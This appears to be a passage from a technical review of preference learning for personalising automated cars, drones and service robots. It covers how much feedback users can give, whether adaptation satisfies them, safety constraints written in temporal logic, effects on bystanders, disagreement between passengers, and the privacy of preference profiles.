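| Liu and Chen | Simulated feeding robot | Comparisons | 50,000 | A program |
| Wang and colleagues (PbARL), simulation | Simulated assistive arm | Comparisons | 5,000 | A program |
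| Merk and colleagues | Acrobatic drone | Comparisons | 1,000 | 1 person |
| Wang and colleagues (PbARL), user study | Real feeding arm | Comparisons, mostly on video | 200 | 8 people |
| Marta and colleagues | Real four-legged robot, trained in simulation | Comparisons | 100 | A program |
| Palan and colleagues | Real robot arm | One demonstration, then comparisons | 15 comparisons | 15 people |
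| Bıyık and colleagues | Real robot arm playing mini-golf | Comparisons | 15 | 10 people |
| Menn and colleagues | Small quadcopter | Comparisons with the best flight so far | 15 flights | 3 people |
| Huang and colleagues | Five simulated drones | "More", "less" or "no change" | About 13 steps per period of correction | Simulated users |
| Wang and colleagues (PrefCLM) | Real feeding arm | A spoken request, then comments | 1 request and 3 rounds of comments | 10 people |
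| Cai and colleagues | Simulated car | Takeovers | 2,900 steps of human control | Human driver |
| Chen and colleagues | Simulated car | Corrected decisions | About 20 | Human driver |

Fifteen to 20 comparisons are realistic when someone sets up a household robot. Palan and colleagues' participants had to wait 45 seconds per query, and at that rate 15 comparisons take about 11 minutes. But the low numbers in the table come from systems with only a few things to learn. The mini-golf robot and the quadcopter could each vary two numbers. A robot with many more settings would need either more answers or a good starting point from earlier users.

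Two hundred comparisons are too many for most products, because they take more than an hour even at 20 seconds each. Someone who relies on a feeding arm at every meal might still find that worthwhile, especially if they could spread the questions over several days. Thousands of answers are realistic only for a manufacturer that collects them from many people.

Passengers can provide much less feedback than householders. Fifteen comparisons between separate pairs of rides would take 30 rides, or three weeks of commuting. Comparing each ride with the best one so far would reduce this to 16 rides, but the passenger would have to remember how the best ride felt. Asking about single merges during a ride is quicker but reveals little. In the example of the two riders, one such answer gave about 0.02 bits, so 20 answers would give at most 0.4 bits, and telling the riders apart with certainty takes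 1 bit.

A car could more realistically start with a driving style that suited most earlier passengers, accept requests such as "leave more room", and ask one short question after some rides. None of these studies tested that combination on real passengers.

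## What adaptation changes, and whether users are better served

Teaching a machine a user's preferences is worth the effort only if the user then likes its behaviour better. Papers on adaptation often merge three claims: that the machine's behaviour changed, that it moved closer to what the user wanted, and that the user was more satisfied. A car may drive differently, but not in the way its passenger wanted. It may also drive as the passenger wanted and still annoy them, for example because they cannot tell why it has sped up.

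Researchers can show that behaviour changed by putting the machine through the same situations before and after adaptation and comparing its speed, path and distance from people. A simulator is enough for this, and Surmann and colleagues used one to show that their car's speed and jerk changed with its preference vector.

To show that the behaviour moved closer to what the user wanted, researchers need evidence that the software has not already learned from, such as the user's answers to new comparisons or the number of corrections the user still makes. Other people's judgements are a weaker substitute. Wang and colleagues asked evaluators whether video clips of their car matched a conservative, neutral or aggressive instruction. The evaluators' answers can show that the car followed the instruction, but not that a passenger would enjoy the ride.

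To measure satisfaction, researchers have to let users try and rate both the adapted and unadapted versions, preferably in random order and without knowing which is which. Users should also try a version adapted to somebody else. Without that test, researchers can't distinguish successful personalisation from a new style that everybody likes better.

### Learning a driver's speed from corrections

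Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* that most projects that personalise driver assistance measure how closely the software copies a person's manual driving. The researchers instead asked 43 drivers whether they liked the result.

Their system controls the car's speed while the driver steers. The standard version stays at or below the speed limit, slows in time for a lower limit and speeds up only after passing the sign for a higher one. The driver can override it with the pedals or change the set speed. In an earlier road study, *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024), 26 people used the same system for a week. Those who made more optional corrections were less satisfied. Further analysis showed that drivers corrected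 the car consistently only in particular places, such as a few of the curves on their commute. The adaptive version therefore learns a speed for each part of a route.

Suppose the car is doing 70 kilometres per hour and the driver accelerates to 80 for 60 metres. The software starts the change 30 metres earlier to allow for a late reaction. It also averages the two speeds to allow for overcorrection and smooths the result, which gives about 75. If the driver accelerates to 80 again on the next trip, the new speed will be about 77.5. When the driver changes the set speed instead, the software copies the change without averaging.

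The participants, who all regularly used driver assistance, drove a 4.5-kilometre country road in a simulator with a moving platform. They drove each version three times and could correct the car on only two of those drives. The adaptive version started with what it had learned from their corrections to the standard version, and updated its speeds after each drive.

| | Standard version | Adaptive version |
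|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction (1–5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the car's speed (1–5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Share of driving time with a correction active | 54.7% | 23.0% |
| Share with a pedal correction | 22.3% | 12.0% |
| Share with a new set speed | 39.8% | 12.4% |

General satisfaction rose for 34 of the 43 participants, stayed the same for three and fell for six. Forty rated the adaptive version higher for speed. For one driver whose speeds the researchers plotted, the car kept changing after every drive at two places where the speed limit rises. Everywhere else, this driver made corrections only on the first drive.

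This is good evidence that the car moved closer to what drivers wanted and that they liked it better. But everyone tried the standard version first, because the adaptive one needed their corrections, so some of the improvement may come from getting used to the simulator. The researchers had also told participants that the systems adjust to drivers' preferences. Nobody tried speeds learned from another driver, so a single new default for everyone might have pleased people nearly as much.

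At least six people preferred the adaptive version's speed but did not give it a higher overall rating. Several said this was because the car gave no explanation for its speed. An earlier correction could make it drive faster or slower than the displayed speed, with no message saying why. The software also learned from accidental inputs, which the affected drivers found irritating to undo.

Experiments in real cars are rarer. In *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2024) adapted a Lexus's driving to spoken requests such as "go faster" or "I feel uncomfortable". A vision-language model in the car turns the request and the camera image into settings for the controllers that handle speed and steering. After the trip, the user can comment, and the software stores the comment in a memory kept for that user, for use in similar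 situations.

The system reduced takeovers by up to 76.9%. In a three-person test of its memory, the takeover rate was 6.67% with the memory, 24.44% without it and 44.44% with the baseline system. Fewer takeovers suggest a better match to users' preferences, but three people are too few to show how well the method would work for others.

### Learning from complaints about routes

Satisfaction also rose in *User-Driven Adaptation* (2024), in which 20 people watched videos of simulated rides. The software chose among four routes on each of three maps, using initially equal weights for travel time, attractive surroundings and road quality. After each ride, participants could complain that the route was too noisy, too bumpy or too long, or that they just disliked it. The software then searched for weights that were close to the old ones, avoided the places people had complained about, and put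 more emphasis on whatever had bothered them.

| | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 20 | 11 | 2 |
| Participants who ranked the chosen route first | 4 | 12 | 19 |
| Median satisfaction (0–1) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The rankings are the most convincing result, because participants also watched the other three routes on each map. However, there was no control group, and the rides lasted only 40 to 80 seconds, so a longer route barely inconvenienced participants. Most people may therefore have wanted the quieter and smoother routes, in which case the software could have pleased them by changing the weights the same way for everyone.

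The researchers also compared the software's weights with those that participants gave at the end. The median similarity rose from 0.926 to 0.990, where 1 is a perfect match. The starting figure is high because this measure gives high scores even to quite different weights. For example, a weight of 60% on travel time and 20% on each of the other two qualities scores 0.87 against equal weights.

People's stated preferences were also unstable. Only seven of the 20 participants gave the same weights before and after the experiment. One participant objected to long routes at first but changed their mind after watching noisy and bumpy rides. This supports asking people to react to real behaviour, although the experiment concerned route choice rather than driving style.

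### A controller that learns from emotion scores

Mo and colleagues at Cornell University built a highway controller that compares emotion scores from different drives instead of asking passengers questions. It uses these comparisons to learn weights for speed, motion sickness and acceleration comfort, but keeps the weight on collision risk fixed.

No human rode in the car. The researchers invented three passengers whose emotion scores come from formulas:

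- Alice's score is simply the car's speed.
- Bob's score is the speed minus 2 × forward or backward acceleration, 3 × sideways acceleration and 4 × motion sickness.
- Zoey's score rises from 0 to 1 with speed while sickness is below 1 on its ten-point scale. At 1 or above, it becomes −1,000 × sickness.

Each passenger had low, medium or high susceptibility to motion sickness, which made nine cases. For each case, the controller learned from 256 one-minute drives, more than four hours in all. The researchers then compared the learned weights with equal weights on the same four test drives.

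| Passenger and susceptibility | Learned weights: speed / sickness / acceleration | Average speed (m/s) | Average sickness | Average emotion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, low | 0.865 / 0.098 / 0.037 | 17.34 → 18.81 | 0.24 → 0.39 | 17.34 → 18.82 |
| Alice, medium | 0.983 / 0.003 / 0.014 | 19.82 → 20.07 | 0.47 → 0.74 | 19.82 → 20.07 |
| Alice, high | 0.973 / 0.003 / 0.024 | 17.94 → 19.83 | 0.55 → 1.14 | 17.94 → 19.84 |
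| Bob, low | 0.135 / 0.806 / 0.059 | 17.19 → 17.16 | 0.25 → 0.23 | 15.43 → 15.49 |
| Bob, medium | 0.200 / 0.648 / 0.152 | 18.41 → 17.17 | 0.45 → 0.37 | 15.85 → 15.10 |
| Bob, high | 0.550 / 0.027 / 0.423 | 16.48 → 17.22 | 0.51 → 0.59 | 13.78 → 14.09 |
| Zoey, low | 0.874 / 0.093 / 0.032 | 17.31 → 19.02 | 0.25 → 0.40 | 0.69 → 0.76 |
| Zoey, medium | 0.823 / 0.087 / 0.090 | 18.66 → 18.89 | 0.47 → 0.60 | 0.75 → 0.76 |
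| Zoey, high | 0.610 / 0.059 / 0.331 | 18.64 → 18.89 | 0.56 → 0.65 | 0.75 → −33.25 |

The car's behaviour clearly changed. For Alice, it drove faster, and its typical acceleration rose by 79% to 139%. The average emotion score improved in seven of the nine cases, but several of these improvements were small or uneven. For Alice with low or medium susceptibility, only one of the four test drives improved, but by enough to raise the average. The reverse happened for Bob with medium susceptibility, where three drives improved and one became much worse.

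A passenger's score can also rise even if they feel worse. When Alice was highly susceptible, her average sickness doubled, but her score still rose because her scoring formula doesn't include sickness.

### Why a weighted sum fails Zoey

When Zoey was highly susceptible, her sickness passed the threshold in one of the four test drives. It stayed at or above 1 for 7.75 seconds, which lowered the score for the whole minute to −135 and the average of all four drives to −33.

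Mo and colleagues had partly allowed for such passengers by making the controller's penalty for sickness rise steeply between 0.75 and 1. But the controller minimises a weighted sum of penalties, so a large enough gain in speed can still outweigh the added sickness. With the weights learned for this case, letting sickness rise from 0.75 to 1 adds about 0.045 to the sum at each moment. Driving at 21 metres per second instead of 17 reduces it by about 0.047, so the controller would choose the higher speed if nothing else changed.

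Zoey would not. The extra speed adds 0.16 to her score at each moment, while crossing the threshold subtracts at least 1,000 from it. A quarter of a second above the threshold would cancel about 26 minutes of benefit from the extra speed.

The comparisons also don't show how bad such a drive is, because each one records only which drive scored higher. Losing by 135 points counts no more than losing by 0.01. The learning procedure gave sickness a weight of only 0.059, and a much larger weight would have protected Zoey better. In a version without the acceleration weight, sickness stayed below 1 in all 12 of her test drives. A more direct remedy would be to forbid any plan in which predicted sickness reaches 1, although this would still depend on the prediction being accurate.

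### What the safety supervisor did

The controller weighs collision risk against its other objectives, so a separate safety supervisor checks every plan. It predicts whether the plan would keep the car on the road and clear of other vehicles for the next 1.5 seconds. If not, it searches a fixed list of commands for a safe one that changes the car's speed and direction as little as possible. If no command on the list is safe, it picks the one that delays the predicted problem longest.

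The supervisor replaced 1.621% of commands during learning, or about four in each one-minute drive. The car had no collisions in 2,304 learning drives and 1,188 test drives. The personal weights affected how often the supervisor intervened. In test drives with the learned weights, it replaced 4.271% of commands for Alice but only 0.625% for Bob, although both were equally and highly susceptible.

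The supervisor could find no safe command on 49 occasions, so the absence of collisions does not guarantee safety. The car also broke its own limits on speed, direction or sideways acceleration 106 times. Most of these cases occurred when the planner found no solution and fell back on a simple command, and 16 occurred when the supervisor intervened. The highest sideways acceleration was 11.7 metres per second squared, more than five times the limit of 2.2, which would frighten a real passenger whatever their preferences.

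### Whether a car can read a passenger's feelings

The Cornell method also depends on a reliable emotion score. The simulation supplied this perfectly, but cameras may not be able to. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025) tested 32 people in a moving simulator. The car took a corner and braked for a stop sign in a calm or a dynamic style, sometimes with a pedestrian crossing. Participants turned a knob to show how comfortable they felt.

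Knob readings showed clear discomfort during cornering and braking, especially in the dynamic style. The pedestrian made no difference to comfort in the calm style but doubled the loss of comfort in the dynamic one. Participants' faces showed little of this discomfort. Of the 24 people whose expressions the software could analyse, 15 had no detectable reaction to the critical event. Eight of the other nine looked happy, and fear was never the dominant expression. If a car's software counted those happy expressions as approval, the car would learn to drive in the style that made people uncomfortable.

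A model that used skin conductance and the car's motion matched people's reported sense of risk much better. But fear, motion sickness and mental effort all affect skin conductance in similar ways, so it would be hard to use it to identify which of the controller's weights to change.

### Service robots: one person or people in general

The clearest evidence for personal adaptation in a moving service robot comes from demonstrations rather than comparisons. In *Learning Personalized Human-Aware Robot Navigation Using Virtual Reality Demonstrations*, de Heuvel, Corral and colleagues (2022) had 24 people spend about 20 minutes in virtual reality drawing the paths they wanted a robot to take around them, then trained a controller for each person. One participant wanted a smooth curve that stayed in view, while another wanted the robot to keep further away and follow the wall.

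The personal controllers took longer paths and kept further from people than two standard planners did. Participants rated the personal controllers significantly better for comfort, distance and overall preference. They also tried a real robot and gave it 4.3 out of 5 for reflecting their preferences. However, participants always saw their personal controller last and never tried another participant's.

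Training on comparisons produced smaller changes. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) collected 2,325 answers from 31 people, who compared the same pairs of robot paths in virtual reality and in two kinds of video. The researchers trained one policy per interface on the pooled answers. The virtual-reality policy kept 1.33 metres from people at the closest point, compared with 1.25 metres for a policy trained without comparisons. Average speed and path length stayed the same. The policy trained on videos from above came closer to people, at 1.20 metres.

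People gave the same answer in two interfaces only about 70% of the time. This may mean that preferences depend on how people see the robot, but ordinary inconsistency could also explain it. If each answer has an 18% chance of going against the person's real preference, two sets of answers will agree about 70% of the time even when the interface has no effect. Nobody rated the finished policies, so the study shows that behaviour changed but not that users were more satisfied.

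Some systems that learn from "preferences" do not try to fit individuals. In *SPLC*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to cross crowds using 2,000 comparisons made by a program. The program always ranks a path without a collision above one with a collision. If the paths are equal on collisions, it ranks the one that makes more progress higher, with a preference label of about 70%. That label drops, but never below 62%, if the robot gets too close to people more often on that path. Close passes therefore never reverse the ranking, although many people might prefer a slower robot that keeps its distance.

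Chen and colleagues tested the reward with three training algorithms, on 500 simulated crossings each:

| Training algorithm | Success with hand-written reward | Success with human-labelled reward | Success with SPLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 93.4% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| CQL | 36.4% | 82.6% | 95.4% |
| TD3BC | 82.4% | 62.2% | 90.6% |

With CQL, the collision rate fell from 63.6% under the hand-written reward to 4.6%. With IQL, the difference in success was small enough to be chance, and average travel time fell from 11.95 to 11.37 seconds. The researchers did not measure distance from people or average speed. In the examples they plotted, the robot went around dense groups earlier and chose emptier areas. A real robot got past five pedestrians in a demonstration. These results show better navigation by the standards written into the program, but the human labels may have reflected other things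 that people care about.

In *HALO* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2025), the feedback did come from people. Annotators looked at recordings from a robot's camera and answered questions such as whether the robot could turn left, speed up or slow down, and whether it was in danger. The software used the answers to rank possible movements and trained a single reward function for everybody.

The researchers tested a wheeled robot at a crosswalk, on a dimly lit pavement and in a corridor with glass walls, with ten trials in each place. A policy trained on this reward reached its goal in 80% of trials at the crosswalk, 90% on the pavement and 80% in the corridor. The same algorithm with a hand-written reward reached it in 50%, 10% and 0%. The policy trained on this reward also stayed much closer to the path a human operator had driven. In the corridor, its largest gap from that path averaged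 1.26 metres, compared with 5.32 metres with the hand-written reward.

How far the robot stayed from people depended on how it used the reward. On the dim pavement, adding the reward to a conventional planner made the robot leave a wide space around pedestrians. This lengthened its path from 1.16 to 1.31 times the human operator's, and it reached the goal in seven trials, down from ten. The trained policy was more successful but passed closer to people. Seneviratne and colleagues describe these distances only in words and do not report speeds. Pedestrians did not rate the robot, so it is unclear which version they would have preferred.

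A robot can please people without adapting to each of them. In *NaviSTAR* (2023), eight people rated the comfort and naturalness of a robot that used a single preference-trained policy. It scored 93 on a scale from 20 to 100, compared with 80 to 89 for three alternatives.

### Which claims hold for real users

| | Behaviour changed | Moved closer to what users wanted | Users were more satisfied |
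|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Yes, in simulators and a real car | Yes: 43 drivers in a simulator and 3 people in a real car made fewer corrections | Yes: 43 drivers in a simulator |
| Service robots | Yes, in simulation and on real robots | Yes: 24 people said a real robot mostly reflected their preferences | Yes: 24 people in virtual reality and 18 with real feeding arms |
| Drones | Yes, in simulation and real flight | Weak evidence: 3 people each tuned a backflip | No evidence |

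The table leaves out the 20 people in the route-choice study, who judged routes rather than driving style. The 18 people who used feeding arms took part in two experiments described earlier. Eight of them made comparisons, and ten gave spoken requests and comments. Merk and colleagues showed that a policy trained on one person's comparisons can fly a real drone, but they did not show that its user liked the flight better.

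Participants in the experiments behind the satisfaction results never tried a machine adapted to somebody else. The results show that users liked the adapted machine better than the standard one, but not that each user needed a machine adapted to them individually. Testing this would often take little extra work. Schwager and colleagues already had a set of learned speeds for each of their 43 drivers, and one lap of their road takes about three and a half minutes. Each driver could have made one more drive with another participant's speeds.

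## Keeping personal preferences within safety limits

Some drivers like to roll through stop signs or follow the car ahead closely, and a drone owner may enjoy flying low over the neighbours' gardens. A machine that learns preferences will learn these too, and a better learning method will reproduce them more faithfully. Experience may not correct such preferences. A rolling stop saves a few seconds nearly every time and very rarely causes a crash, so almost all the feedback a driver gets is pleasant. If it does cause a crash, the victim may be a pedestrian whose preferences the system never asked about. Tesla offered rolling stops as part of its more assertive driving profiles until 2022.

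The main approach is to use a person's preferences only to choose among behaviours that satisfy the safety rules. A passenger could decide how early the car brakes for a stop sign, but not whether it stops. For this to work, engineers have to write the rules precisely enough for a computer to check, and the learning method must be unable to break a rule to satisfy a preference.

### Traffic rules as formulas

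Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, write the rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time. Their rules require a car to eventually stop at a stop sign and never reverse. While someone is using a pedestrian crossing, an approaching car must keep its speed within a limit and stay short of the crossing until the person has gone.

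The logic also gives each trajectory a score, called its robustness, which measures how comfortably the trajectory satisfies the rule or how badly it breaks it:

1. A simple condition scores its margin. With a limit of 5 metres per second, driving at 4 scores +1 and driving at 7 scores −2.
2. "A and B" scores the lower of the two parts, and "A or B" scores the higher.
3. "Always" takes the lowest score over the whole period, and "eventually" takes the highest.

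A positive total means that the trajectory satisfies the rule, and a negative total means that it breaks it.

Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2021), in *Specifying User Preferences Using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, added weights to the parts of such formulas. Karagulle and colleagues learn these weights from comparisons. In a simplified version of the crossing rule, the score is

min(w₁ × distance margin, w₂ × speed margin)

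Suppose ride A stops 6 metres before the crossing but approaches at only 1 metre per second below the speed limit. Ride B stops 2 metres before the crossing and stays 3 metres per second below the limit. Ride C is as slow as B but stops half a metre onto the crossing while someone is walking there.

| | Distance margin | Speed margin | Score with weights 1 and 1 | Score with weights 0.2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
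| Ride A | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ride B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Ride C | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

The first pair of weights fits a passenger who says they prefer B, and the second fits one who prefers A. Ride C comes last with both. Multiplying a number by a positive weight never changes its sign, and the sign of the lowest or highest of several numbers depends only on their signs. With any positive weights, legal trajectories therefore still score above zero and illegal ones below it, however long the formula is. If a user prefers an illegal ride to a legal one, no permitted weights fit that answer, so the software fits as many of the other answers as it can.

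A car can't do better than stop completely, so the condition "speed equals zero" has a margin of 0 at best. Every legal stop would therefore get the same score. Karagulle and colleagues instead set the margin to plus infinity if the car stops and minus infinity if it doesn't. The other parts of the rule can then rank the legal stops, and any rolling stop, however slow, ranks below them all.

The guarantee covers only the rules in the formula, and it holds only if the car detects the pedestrian. It also doesn't determine which rule the car should break when it cannot satisfy them all. Suppose a car must either go 1 metre onto the crossing or exceed the speed limit by 1 metre per second. With weights of 0.2 and 1, the first choice scores −0.2 and the second −1, so preferences learned from legal rides would send the car onto the crossing. Engineers could avoid this by switching to fixed weights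 whenever every option breaks a rule.

### Stop signs, crossings and overtaking

Karagulle and colleagues tested their method on eight people aged 25 to 35. For each of the two rules, they simulated 100 legal trajectories, grouped them into 50 pairs and asked each participant to choose one trajectory from each pair. The software learned from 35 of the answers and predicted the other 15, and they repeated this with ten random splits. They compared the method with a Bradley-Terry model and a support vector machine, a general-purpose classifier.

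| Method | Correct predictions, stop sign | Correct predictions, pedestrian crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal logic, best of 1,000 random sets of weights | 77.0% | 91.4% |
| Temporal logic, gradual adjustment of the weights | 72.4% | Too slow to test |
| Bradley-Terry | 75.7% | 88.4% |
| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% |

With eight participants, the differences between the best version and the other two methods are too small to show that temporal logic predicts people's preferences better. Those two methods also used fairly crude features, mostly the strength of fast and slow fluctuations in the recorded signals. The useful result is that restricting the software to rule-abiding rewards did not noticeably reduce its accuracy.

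Another test used one participant's answers about the stop sign. The researchers generated illegal trajectories, paired each with a legal one, and checked which of the two each learned model ranked higher.

| Method | Legal ride ranked higher, after training on legal rides only | After adding 50 legal–illegal pairs to the training |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal logic | 100% | 100% |
| Bradley-Terry | 40% | 87% |
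| Support vector machine | 31% | 100% |

The mathematics of temporal logic guarantees its 100% score. Both ordinary methods favoured illegal rides more often than not, even though this participant had seen only legal rides in the original comparisons. An unsafe preference can therefore come from the software's guesses about unfamiliar behaviour as well as from the user. Adding examples of illegal driving helped a lot, but engineers would have to think of every kind of violation in advance, and a perfect score on 50 pairs doesn't guarantee a correct answer on the next one.

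Answering 50 queries could be overwhelming. In *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues cut the number to at most 12 by choosing each query for its information gain. Professional racing drivers recorded 17 legal drives for each of two situations, a pedestrian crossing and an overtaking manoeuvre. Eleven people then compared drives in a simulator, which took less than 20 minutes per situation. The learned weights matched 94% of the answers used for training. Participants also answered three further queries per situation, comparing the highest-scoring drive with the lowest-scoring one, a middling one and a random one. The weights predicted 79% of these choices. The simulator's moving platform was switched off, so participants judged the drives without feeling the car's motion.

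A formula that contains only legal requirements may have no part that corresponds to what a passenger cares about. To have enough weights to learn from, the researchers added conditions that any sensible drive satisfies, such as very loose limits on acceleration.

These two studies ranked existing trajectories. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) also generated new ones for a simulated robot. The robot had to visit one of two areas and then a third while avoiding a forbidden zone. Reversing one of five comparisons changed its path. No users took part, and an expert still had to write the formula.

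### Penalties, constraints and checks

A simpler option is to add a safety penalty to the reward. Suppose a rolling stop scores 0.6 on speed, a full stop scores 0.2, and the reward subtracts 0.5 for failing to stop fully. Rider 1 from the merging example has a weight of 0.8 on speed. A second rider has the same tastes but answers more consistently, which doubles the learned weight to 1.6.

| | Reward with a speed weight of 0.8 | Reward with a speed weight of 1.6 |
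|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.32 |
| Rolling stop | 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.02 | 1.6 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.46 |

The penalty prevents a rolling stop for the first rider but not for the second, because it fails whenever the weight on speed is above 1.25. A hard constraint removes the rolling stop from the car's options before the software calculates any rewards, so the car makes a full stop even if the weight on speed is 1,000.

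A penalty is safer if the learned weights have an upper limit. Mo and colleagues make their three passenger weights add up to 1 and give collision risk a fixed weight equal to all three together. A maximum weight of 1 would keep the gain from rolling in the stop-sign example to at most 0.4, less than the penalty of 0.5.

However, the passenger's preferences still affected how close their car came to a collision. The penalty applies when the predicted time to collision falls below five seconds. In test drives with the learned weights, where both passengers were highly prone to motion sickness, the shortest time to collision averaged 3.8 seconds for Bob and 1.6 seconds for Alice, who cares only about speed. Each average comes from only four simulated drives.

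*Drive My Way*, by Wang and colleagues, protects the safety term less well, because a user's instruction can change its weight and limits.

*Adaptive Autopilot* (2024) trains aggressive, normal and conservative policies with a limit on headway, the gap to the vehicle in front. Its algorithm uses a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that rises during training while the policy breaks the limit. For the rider with a weight of 1.6, the penalty would rise from 0.5 to above 0.64, where it outweighs the benefit of rolling. Engineers therefore choose the limit and don't have to guess the right penalty. But methods of this kind usually control the average amount of violation in training, so a policy can meet the limit on average and still break it in a rare situation.

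Some researchers learn the safety limits from people's judgements, since experts cannot write down every rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) does this for simulated robots, automated driving and language models. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses separate labels for "safe" and "preferred", because people may prefer some unsafe behaviour. Its method has a tolerance setting, and loosening it can produce a policy that occasionally breaks the limits.

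*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) looks for limits that users share even though they want different speeds, destinations or directions. This could reveal rules that nobody thought to write down. But if most drivers share a bad habit, such as rolling stops, the inferred limits will allow it. Learned limits are therefore better as an addition to the traffic code than as a substitute for it.

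A separate check can also examine each action just before the machine carries it out, whatever the policy has learned. For example, the supervisor in Mo and colleagues' controller replaced 1.621% of commands during learning. It catches the planner's mistakes as well as bad preferences, but it relies on predictions of what other vehicles will do. When the researchers repeated the experiment without a weight for acceleration, the car had one collision in 2,304 learning drives. Chen and colleagues use a simpler check that gives their car's stored style rules priority only when the measured risk is low.

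Hard constraints, penalties and final checks can work together. A hard constraint suits a clear legal duty, such as stopping at a stop sign. It suits graded risks less well, because driving carries some chance of a collision even on an empty road, and a car required to avoid all risk could never move. A penalty can represent such risks if users cannot change its weight, and a final check can catch some of what the other two miss. The check should rarely have to act, because emergency corrections every few minutes would make the ride unpleasant.

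### People outside the machine

A legal manoeuvre can still be unpleasant for other people. A car may merge into a gap that is legally long enough but force the driver behind to brake, or pass a cyclist at the minimum legal distance. A drone may fly at a legal height and still disturb people below. The passenger's or owner's answers don't reflect these effects unless that person cares about them.

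In the merging example, rider 1 gains 0.42 by merging at once instead of waiting. If the driver behind loses 0.6 on a comparable scale, the two are worse off overall, but a reward learned from rider 1 alone would still rate merging at once above waiting. Engineers could add a term for other people's braking or discomfort and fix its weight so that no passenger can lower it. They would then have to decide how much a stranger's inconvenience counts against a passenger's time, and collecting more comparisons from passengers cannot answer that question.

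In *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving* (2018), participants took the viewpoint of another driver and compared an ordinary automated car with a "cohesive" one designed to fit in with the surrounding traffic. They were significantly more willing to share the road with the cohesive car and said they would judge its passengers less harshly. Many described it as safe or predictable, although one found it rigid. The experiment had only about a dozen participants, and they only imagined being on the road with the cars.

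Researchers can also ask people on foot, as Shiba and colleagues did when employees rated a delivery robot they met in a corridor. That robot had a few programmed behaviours. A more relevant experiment would have one group of people personalise a car or robot and another group walk or cycle past it. So far, the claim that personalisation makes these machines worse for people nearby is supported by argument, not by an experiment of this kind.

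Traffic law already gives other road users some protection beyond specific limits. Germany's road traffic regulations, for example, require everyone in traffic to avoid hindering or bothering others more than is unavoidable in the circumstances. This duty applies to merging, but it is much harder to express in temporal logic than a minimum distance, so a car could satisfy every formula its engineers wrote and still drive in a way a court would consider inconsiderate.

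### Passengers who disagree

Many rides carry more than one person, and a household robot usually serves a whole family. If rider 1 and rider 2 share a taxi, the car can merge at once, merge gently or wait. Their rewards from the earlier examples are:

| | Rider 1 | Rider 2 | Largest loss for either rider, compared with their favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge at once | 0.64 | −0.26 | 0.28 |
| Merge gently | 0.48 | −0.07 | 0.16 |
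| Wait | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.42 |

The car waits if it maximises the less satisfied rider's reward, but merges gently if it tries to keep either rider from losing much compared with their favourite option. Both rules are meant to be fair, but like averaging the riders' weights, they work only if the riders' rewards are on the same scale.

Some conflicts between passengers should be easier to settle. Someone about to be sick has a stronger claim than someone who would like to arrive a minute earlier, so a car could treat motion sickness as a limit and divide the remaining choices among the passengers. Giving the most cautious passenger control over everything would be simpler, but it would let one person overrule three others on matters of taste. Any rule that adds up weighted preferences also gives passengers a reason to exaggerate theirs.

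Shared rides can also distort learning. If a parent asks for gentler driving because a baby is asleep, the car may still drive slowly when the parent commutes alone. The software should at least record who was in the car, or let users mark a request as temporary. Researchers could test these design arguments fairly easily by having pairs of people with different learned preferences ride together under each rule.

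### What a preference profile reveals

More evidence supports the privacy concern, although most of it comes from how people drive rather than how they like to be driven. *Driver2vec* (Yang, Hallac and colleagues, 2021) identified drivers from ten seconds of sensor data, with an average accuracy of 83.1% when choosing between two people from a dataset of 51 drivers.

*DriveDNA* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2026) used 975 hours of everyday driving by 465 people. Given five minutes of driving from people it had not seen in training, its best model of vehicle motion rated two samples from the same driver as more alike than two from different drivers 93.5% of the time. The model did this partly by recognising the car or the traffic conditions. When the researchers compared only samples from the same model of car in similar conditions, the figure fell to 81.1%, still far above the 50% expected by chance.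 Removing names from driving records is therefore weak protection, and *Driving Privacy Forward* (2024) warns that supposedly anonymised vehicle data can allow companies to profile drivers.

A short list of preference weights does much less to identify a person than the recordings and answers used to learn the weights, or the times and places of the rides. If a profile holds five weights and each can take five distinguishable values, there are only 5⁵ = 3,125 possible profiles. In a city with a million riders, an average of 320 people would share each one.

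Even a profile that doesn't identify anyone by itself can reveal something about a named account holder. Haselberger and colleagues cite many studies that link preferred driving styles to personality traits. These correlations hold across groups, so a company may not be able to infer one passenger's personality from five numbers, but other information can be more direct. For their controller, Mo and colleagues assume that the car has data on how easily each passenger gets motion sick, can measure their emotions and can detect whether they are looking inside or outside the car. A real version would probably need a camera pointed at the passenger and would store their susceptibility to motion sickness, which is close to medical information.

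Insurers have an obvious interest in users' preference profiles. *Privacy Preserving Driving Style Recognition* (2015) describes insurance linked to driving behaviour and proposes a way to classify drivers as aggressive or defensive without exposing the underlying records. This protects the details of their trips, but the label alone could raise someone's premium. Basing premiums on a passenger's preference profile would also be a mistake, since Basu and colleagues found that people often want an automated car to drive differently from how they drive themselves.

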